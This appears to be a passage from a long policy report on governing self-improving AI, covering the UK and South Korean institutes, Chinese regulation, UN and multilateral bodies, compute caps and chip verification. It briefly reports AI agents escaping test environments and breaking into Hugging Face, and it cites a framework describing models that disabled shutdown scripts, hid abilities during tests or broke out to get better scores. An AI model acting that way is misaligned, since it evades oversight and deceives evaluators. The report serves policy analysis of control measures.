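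The institute's longest-running trend is in the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. This length used to double every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the strongest models released since then are improving faster still. Over two years, tasks become 8 times as long if their length doubles every eight months, and about 28 times as long if it doubles every five.

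All these tests measure what a model can do, whereas METR's work at Anthropic measured how fast a company was improving its models. The institute could see a jump in skill from one model to the next, but it would need the company's records to tell how much of the jump came from AI systems doing AI research.

The institute's directors are nonetheless worried about AI self-improvement. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November, they warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They wrote that no reliable evidence shows today's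 safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter in Parliament on 30 November and called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI.

### When a company says no

If a company refuses to share a model, the institute has no legal remedy. In 2024, soon after the institute was set up, a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given it access to models before release, although they had agreed to at Bletchley Park. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, the committee could only ask the next government to name those developers.

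In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. On 22 September, two days before the request became public, the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

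The White House then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a report of 11 October that developers could again share models before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

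The AI Security Institute can still test a model once it is on sale, or study models that anyone can download. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so open models give it a rough idea of what the leading companies were selling about half a year ago. It would learn nothing from either method about a model that a company keeps for its own research.

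Having the model also creates dangers. A 2026 incident in the institute's evaluations showed that government testers need containment as strict as they would demand of a company.

### The promised law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still has no frontier AI law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that cannot agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords want emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems.

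The government has tried to add AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill to cover AI systems that evade human oversight, and look at how to identify and report near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

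Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, believes the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose more narrowly, as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Both could be right, since a government may take wide powers for a limited purpose. The practical limits are still unsettled because secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

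According to Smith, the amendment would apply to a developer as a critical supplier. If an energy company used model B, the government could regulate B and its developer. Model A, which the developer used to build B and never sold, supplies no essential service. Officials might ask about A while inspecting the developer, but only if they could connect it to the safety of B. The amendment would therefore be a weak tool against self-improvement, even with its inspection powers.

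Smith objects that regulation already delays British access to new models, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. But the UK has no frontier AI law, so the British figure can't be the result of one. The EU's AI Act might explain why the EU figure is higher, but so might European privacy and competition rules.

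The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go much further. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British AI safety rules, including the lack of statutory access to models, insufficient controls on training and internal use, no mandatory incident reports and no power to halt deployment. A law that filled all ten gaps would impose requirements on internal models that the EU's AI Act does not clearly impose. The government normally responds to such reports within two months, but it doesn't have to accept the recommendations.

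The committee concedes that most leading developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is an important exception, because it is based in London and does much of its research there. Britain could require DeepMind to report on how its London staff use internal models, and could inspect their offices. DeepMind could respond by moving sensitive projects to California, but moving a large research staff is much harder than keeping one model off European computers.

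### South Korea's law and its limits

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside a government-funded research centre. The country's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the institute a legal basis, but the science minister holds the powers to investigate and issue orders.

The act's main safety duties apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. If the minister suspects a violation, officials can demand documents and inspect the company's premises. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation.

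"Life cycle" is broad enough to include training, but the duties fall only on "AI business operators", meaning companies that provide AI to others or offer products and services that use it. A laboratory that kept all its models to itself would not be one. A company that sold B would have to manage the risks of B's training, but the act doesn't clearly cover A. The act applies to conduct abroad only if that conduct affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and an American company could argue that a research model used only in California affects neither.

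The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years spends $20,000 about every three minutes. The fine for ignoring an order from the minister would not matter to such a company, though the order itself would if the company wanted to keep its Korean customers.

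### Other institutes and their network

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Most are smaller than the UK institute and have no regulatory powers. Japan created its institute in February 2024 within an agency that promotes information technology, and has mostly used it to write guidance on testing. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate and advise companies but contains no penalties. India announced an institute in January 2025 that spreads its work across universities and research centres, with particular attention to Indian languages and social conditions.

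An international network has linked many of these bodies since November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

The members run joint tests to check whether different institutes get the same results from the same model. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. The third, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks, and how the results changed with the language and the test settings.

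This is slow, technical work, but any international limit on AI capabilities would depend on it. If a British laboratory scored a model at 60 and a Japanese one scored it at 70, a company could dispute any rule that took effect at a score of 65. The network can make its members' measurements more consistent, but it has no right to obtain a model, and its joint tests have used models that were already available.

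### Whether voluntary access yields better information

Supporters of voluntary access believe that companies tell a cooperative laboratory more than they would tell a regulator. A company that gives the institute a model gets free testing by experts who can't fine it, so it has a reason to hand over versions without safeguards, explain how its defences work and answer questions quickly. If those experts could impose penalties, the company's lawyers would review every answer.

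The record partly supports the case for voluntary testing. The British institute was testing unreleased models in 2024, almost two years before the EU could demand access to one. It found dozens of vulnerabilities that companies could fix before launch. Compulsory rules can also produce little information. California's incident form requires very few details, and the EU's AI Act limits what officials may request.

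Several of the most revealing facts of 2026 emerged under legal pressure. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators about far more escapes by its agents than it had told the public. The EU's AI Office made formal requests after documents provided voluntarily proved insufficient. Even METR, which got unusually deep access by agreement, had to publish its report without most of its best evidence.

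Voluntary access is also least reliable when it matters most, because a company has the strongest reason to refuse when one of its models has behaved badly or its research has suddenly sped up. If only companies with good news cooperate, the institute will form too favourable a picture of the industry, however good its tests are. The institute may also soften what it publishes because it depends on companies for future access. The Commons committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

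The claim that voluntary access yields better information is therefore plausible for an individual test with a willing company, but not for the industry as a whole. A government can also compel companies to cooperate and still keep much of their candour, if it assigns voluntary cooperation and enforcement to separate bodies. In American aviation, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA since 1976. NASA cannot punish them, but the aviation regulator can still inspect and enforce the rules. Britain could leave the institute as a laboratory and give another body the power to demand models and records, much as South Korea keeps its institute separate from the minister's powers.

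For assessing self-improvement, a company's internal records of how much AI is speeding up its research matter more than access to its models. Companies already have a commercial reason to let experts test a product before launch, but much less reason to hand over those records.

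## China's regulators

In China, a company may not offer a chatbot to the public until officials have registered it. Britain's institute has no such power. But China's binding rules mostly govern what the public uses, and the main one expressly exempts models that a company keeps to itself. Official warnings about self-improving AI appear in guidance, which companies don't have to follow.

### Registration before launch

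The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's lead regulator for AI. It also regulates the internet, and it answers to both the Communist Party and the government. It writes many rules jointly with ministries whose main job is to promote industry. Its most important AI rule is the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, translated in full in Digital Policy Alert's *China*. The measures apply the strictest checks to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot.

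A company that wants to launch a generative AI service must first carry out a security assessment, by itself or with an outside firm. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and officials test the service before the national office registers it. The company must also file details of its algorithm within ten working days of launch. Registration works much like a licence. The CAC had registered 346 generative services by the end of March 2025, so the procedure is routine.

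The tests come from a standards committee called TC260, which works under the CAC's guidance. Under its 2024 requirements, companies must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Most of the 31 risks on TC260's list concern content, beginning with threats to state power and "core socialist values". None of the tests measures whether a model can do AI research.

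### The exclusion for research

Article 2 of the Interim Measures, as translated in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, limits them to services offered to the public in China. It excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. If a Chinese company used model A to build model B and sold only B, it would have to register B but not A. The Chinese text leaves little doubt about this, whereas lawyers can argue about whether the European Union's AI Act covers A.

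The CAC added this exclusion after consulting the public on a draft in April 2023. The law firm Han Kun (2023) found the final version more tolerant of immature services and more encouraging of innovation than the draft.

Officials could still learn something about A through B. The Interim Measures let them inspect a service and require its provider to explain where the training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works. If A had written part of B's training data, a full answer would mention A. But officials would have to ask, and the answer wouldn't show how much of the company's research A was doing.

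Later rules have mostly applied to AI services offered to the public. A regulation on AI companions requires a security assessment when a service launches, makes a major change to its technology or reaches a million registered users, according to a University of Cologne blog. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports tougher enforcement that year, driven by labeling requirements for AI-generated content and by industry-specific rules.

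Ethics review is the main exception. Since December 2023, companies and institutes doing sensitive research in fields such as AI have had to set up an ethics committee and get its approval before they start. For some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health, outside experts must also check the committee's decision. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers the regulations specifically on AI ethics review that the government added in 2026. Ethics review can apply to model A before anyone uses it. But the company's own committee decides first, and it isn't clear that an agent that writes training code is one of the projects that need an outside check.

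### The Cybersecurity Law and incident reports

China has no general AI law. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) reports that plans for one have stalled and that the government prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws. Legal scholars have published several drafts, including one that would protect whistleblowers, but none has official status.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) notes that the amendments raise fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties and add an Article 20 on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, judges that the article creates no new binding duties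 for developers and is mainly a policy signal.

China's separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, discussed in Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*, set shorter reporting deadlines than either American state law. Network operators generally have four hours to report a serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If a Chinese developer's research agent broke into another Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim would probably have to report the attack the same day. The rules would not require a developer to report that its agents had taken over more of its research.

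| Document | Status | Does it cover a model used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | No |
| Science ethics review (2023) | Binding | Yes, if the research is sensitive |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Binding, but no new duties for developers | No |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting (2025) | Binding | Only if a serious incident occurs |
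| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Yes |

### Official guidance on loss of control

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first version mentioned that AI might one day copy itself and seek power over people. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the second version, published in 2025, made preventing loss of control a governing principle. The second version also covered returning to an earlier version of a model when research goes wrong, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

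The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on 14 September and deals with self-improvement directly. In its preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, and warns that its speed and direction could escape human control. TC260 seems to use the term for today's partial loop, whereas Anthropic reserves it for a closed one.

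The framework also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. The last case closely resembles the July attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the Interim Measures, the framework includes guidelines for research and development.

TC260 recommends grading risks by where people use an AI system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. These criteria would suit a public product better than a research model. Model A might be extremely capable but have only a few hundred users, all of them engineers, so two of the three criteria could make it look fairly safe.

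Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told the state broadcaster that the framework is guidance rather than mandatory law, but that regulators can assess a company against it when they supervise that company (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treated the framework's second version as a possible preview of later technical standards.

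President Xi Jinping has also called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 that is quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated this list almost word for word in September, but no binding rule has yet applied it to AI research.

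### Testers without powers

China has no single counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute. Instead, several universities, laboratories and state-linked think tanks formed a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025. Its members, which include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do safety research, advise the government and represent China in talks abroad, but the network can't order a company to hand over a model.

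Concordia AI also monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

Chinese institutions disagree about how urgent the risk of AI escaping human control is. In late 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that this might happen but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China).

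Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at a CAC technical centre, said in September that China still lacked regular expert tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails (CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). Another official described a system of company self-assessments, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. The CAC has far more practice than most foreign regulators at checking models before launch, but it has mainly judged their answers. It would need different tests and a company's internal records to measure whether AI was speeding up that company's research.

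### The Chinese debate on self-improvement

Chinese companies discuss self-improvement openly as a goal. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers published a technical roadmap with five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026).

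In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims that people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks no Chinese outlet of such authority has used stronger language on the subject. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and jacquesthibs cautions that it may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

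The most detailed Chinese proposal for controlling self-improvement is an essay by a newspaper commentator, not state policy. The business newspaper *Economic Observer* published it in its opinion column in July, and the website Huxiu republished it as *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself").

The essay divides full self-improvement into five steps. An AI system identifies its own weaknesses, proposes a change, carries it out and independently checks the result, and the new version then repeats the process with less human help. By this definition, no public case has completed all five steps, because people still make the main decisions.

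The commentator objects that OpenAI and Anthropic would regulate according to a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe, without controlling the individual steps of the loop. Society usually handles new risks like a rising river, by raising the dam whenever the water rises. This fails if the water comes all at once, or if automation leaves fewer people watching the river. The essay therefore sets rules according to how much of the research an AI system does:

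| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra restrictions |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions; require outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special permit and continuous audit |
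| 5 | Full self-improvement | Ban unsupervised development in principle; require the highest safety level and joint international assessment for every experiment |

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve would probably be at level 2, because people choose the score it optimizes. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, which suggests level 3. Anthropic would need a permit once Claude did most of that research.

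Four "gates" would stop the steps from joining into a closed loop:

- The **capability gate** limits what a system may change about itself and what original research it may do. A company might let an agent tune existing training code but not design a new kind of model.
- The **resource gate** controls access to key resources such as computing power. An agent could then design a large training run but not start one.
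- The **evaluation gate** separates the steps, so that the system proposing a change doesn't also judge whether it worked.
- At the **deployment gate**, a person has to approve every major change before it takes effect.

The essay also proposes requiring tamper-proof experiment logs, prompt reporting of anomalies, real access to models for outside bodies, named people responsible for each system, and liability insurance that matches the level.

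This scheme would cover model A whether or not the company sold it. It has no compute threshold, so better algorithms couldn't take A below one. Deciding which level applies would be difficult. A company could divide its research among four tools, each with a fixed goal, and claim that all of them were at level 2 even if together they did most of the research, so the regulator would have to classify the whole research process. The evaluation gate would also be weak if a second copy of the same model did the judging, since both copies would tend to miss the same faults. Human approval at the deployment gate could become a formality, as it could under the SAFE Act's oversight clause.

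### Whether the state could simply order a halt

China's regulators have only narrow formal power to stop AI development. Under the Interim Measures, they can order a provider to correct a violation and can suspend its service if it refuses, but they can't use these rules to halt training or internal use. Some people still think China could stop a dangerous project more easily than a democracy could, because its leaders have a lot of informal power over companies.

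Judging by past cases, China's leaders could probably make an AI company stop a training run within a day or two, while the US government might have to find a suitable law first. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of the financial technology company Ant Group, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. In July 2021, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its listing in New York. Neither company had a realistic chance of getting a court to reverse the decision.

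In both cases, though, officials reacted to something everyone could see. A research model inside a company is much less visible, and the company has good reason to hide a problem from an authority that can ruin it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that China's frontier developers have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, and that the country lacks binding rules as strong as California's SB 53.

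China's leaders also want the technology. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" in the same framework that warns of loss of control. In 2025 the government set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes a joint policy document from May 2026 in which the CAC, the state planning agency and the industry ministry treated agents as future digital infrastructure. Officials who had promised rapid growth in AI would find it hard to halt a leading company's research over a warning that might be wrong, especially while American chip controls were already holding the company back.

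No independent regulator in China could decide to stop an AI project in place of the country's leaders. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* examines a proposal for national regulators that could shut down training runs without political interference, and points out that regulatory independence is not even an aspiration in China's political system. The Chinese state could therefore stop a project very quickly once its leaders decided to, but they would be less likely than an independent regulator to decide in time.

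Regulators' informal power would be more useful if they had better information. Every company that launches a chatbot already has to go through the CAC's registration process. The CAC could add questions about how much of the development work AI did and which unreleased models were used. This would miss companies that release nothing, but most leading Chinese developers regularly launch new models.

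## International bodies and the problem of verification

China's leaders could probably halt an AI project in China, and the US government has already kept American models off the market. But neither is likely to stop its own companies' research while the other country's companies continue theirs. An international limit on self-improvement could solve this problem if each side could check that the other was complying. No international body has the power to check compliance, and some of the technical methods for doing so barely exist.

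### The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue

The United Nations set up two AI bodies in August 2025, and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) defines what each may do. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. The panel reviews existing research and publishes a yearly report, plus shorter briefs when it sees fit. Its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments which law to pass.

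In a preliminary report released in July 2026, the UN scientific panel warned that policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Self-improvement is an extreme case of this problem because the early signs of a runaway loop are ambiguous.

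The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first brief in September, about the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three were present in July. The panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

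UN officials can't direct the panel's scientific work or veto its findings. But the panel has no right to question a company, read its records or test its models, so it depends on what companies and outside investigators disclose.

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts at most two days a year. The first was due in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. The chairs of the 2027 meeting will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may then reconsider the mandates of both bodies in its 2027–28 session.

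Neither body is allowed to deal with military AI. If a defence ministry automated its own AI research, the project would be outside both mandates, even if it was the most advanced in the world.

The UN Security Council can give binding orders to states, and it met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. But the United States and China are both permanent members with a veto, so the council can't impose a limit on either.

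### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman as saying in November that WAICO now had 38 founding members and that China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement.

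WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. China's spokesman also stressed help for developing countries. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, discusses WAICO in connection with the role of global "norms-setter" for AI.

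None of these functions includes inspecting a laboratory or limiting research. WAICO could still help with verification if its members agreed on common definitions for reporting training compute or incidents. But the United States is unlikely to join a body based in Shanghai, so the definitions would need acceptance outside WAICO before they could support a deal between the United States and China.

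### The leaders' call for control

A group of mostly Western leaders began pressing for global controls on AI in September. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes text messages between Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Canada's, Mark Carney. It reports that these leaders see the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology driving its economic growth.

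*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the leaders' joint statement, published on 21 September. The statement had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Most were heads of state or government, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China did not sign, and the United Kingdom and France were not among the original signatories. Kazakhstan signed both this statement and the WAICO agreement.

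The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

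The statement does not mention self-improvement. The institution could address it if one of the thresholds concerned the ability to do AI research. But it would only call a meeting after a model crossed that threshold, and by then the developer might already be using the model to build the next one. Testing before deployment could also miss a model that a company uses only internally.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, wanted governments to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called the proposal for an international institution an excellent first step. He urged countries to press companies to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement until researchers work out how to make it safe, a demand he credited to the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware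 that could verify a later deal between the United States and China.

How much the demand would restrict companies depends heavily on what counts as recursive self-improvement. If it means a closed loop, companies could agree without giving anything up, since none is known to have one. If it includes automated research, Anthropic would have to cut back on work that Claude already leads. The 20 countries have some leverage because AI companies want customers there. But as with the EU's powers, threatening sales works poorly against a company that keeps its best models for internal use.

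On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris that deals more directly with internal models. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the developers to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". Neither the White House accord nor the September statement includes such a commitment. However, the declaration only requires companies to have these mechanisms, and each company still decides when to use them.

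Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration in Paris, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. The governments that signed included the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada, but again not the United States or China. The signatories called progress on verification urgent but did not appoint any inspectors. They agreed to build on the existing network of testing institutes and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks a means of enforcement.

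### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Zeff and colleagues compare the leaders' campaign to the nuclear arms treaties of the early atomic era. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Scientists made a similar proposal earlier in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came from meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The statement called for an international coordinating body and for early-warning thresholds that would show when a model was approaching a red line. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross it.

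The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA check. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

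AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that could help verification. They are expensive physical objects that very few companies can make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. An agency could count the chips, and satellites and power companies could help it find large undeclared sites.

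Software improvements can't be counted in this way. A better training method may be a few hundred lines of code, or an idea that a researcher remembers after changing jobs. It leaves no physical trace, and it lets its owner get more out of every chip they already have. A stolen model will also run on ordinary commercial chips, whereas building a bomb from a stolen design still requires fissile material. It is also harder to tell what the equipment is being used for. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, but the same chips can run both customer services and AI experiments.

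The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, and placed the main inspection duties on everyone else. A limit on AI self-improvement would instead have to bind the United States and China first, because the most advanced research takes place there.

Nuclear inspection also failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA checked only the material that Iraq declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that accept them. An AI agency that visited only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

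### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Since an agency can count chips but not ideas, a treaty might cap the training compute of any single model. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and a modern chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. Each chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a 90-day run at the cap would take about 32,000 chips.

Better algorithms would loosen this cap. The table shows what would happen to it after 18 months at the rate that Chan and colleagues use, a halving of the necessary compute every 4.5 months, and at half and twice that speed:

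| Compute needed halves every | A run at the cap matches a run today of | Compute needed to match a run at the cap today | Chips for a 90-day run of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 4.5 months | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^24 | 2,000 |
| 2.25 months | 2.6 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^23 | 125 |

At the middle rate, a company that obeyed the cap could train a model that would take 16 times the permitted compute today. Cheating would also get easier, because a government secretly building today's most powerful permitted model would need to hide 2,000 chips instead of 32,000. At the fastest rate, it would need to hide only 125, which fit in one room. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic research, progress would move from the middle rate to the fastest, so self-improvement would weaken the cap meant to contain it.

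The agency could keep lowering the cap, but at the middle rate it would have to halve the cap every 4.5 months, and the rule would soon apply to universities and small companies. It would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and the companies keep much of that information secret. The calculation assumes that every improvement works equally well in small and large runs. If some work only at a large scale, small secret projects would benefit less than the table suggests.

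A cap on single runs also leaves out most of the research behind them. A company could run thousands of AI agents and small experiments without any one run coming near 10^26. To limit that activity, a treaty would have to cap the total computing power a company uses for research, which is harder to check.

### Four ways to check compliance

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | How mature it is |
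|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that disappear or change owners | Unregistered chips, and what any chip is doing | The record-keeping is ordinary, but no international registry exists |
| Reports by cloud providers | Customers who rent enough chips for a large run | Developers with their own data centres | Providers already have billing data, but not a common reporting duty |
| Inspection of data centres | Undeclared chips at known sites, and large secret sites | Small sites, and software that inspectors may not examine | Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice, but no treaty covers AI |
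| Checks on workloads | Large training runs that nobody declared | Research that looks like ordinary use | Mostly research proposals |

A chip registry would start at the factory, where manufacturers would record each chip's identity. Owners would then report every sale or move, and inspectors would check a sample. If an owner had secretly removed 1% of the chips registered at a site, an inspector who looked for 300 of them at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

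A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not which of two neighbouring warehouses it is in.

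The main weakness of a registry is the chips that companies have already bought, some of which are hard to trace. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

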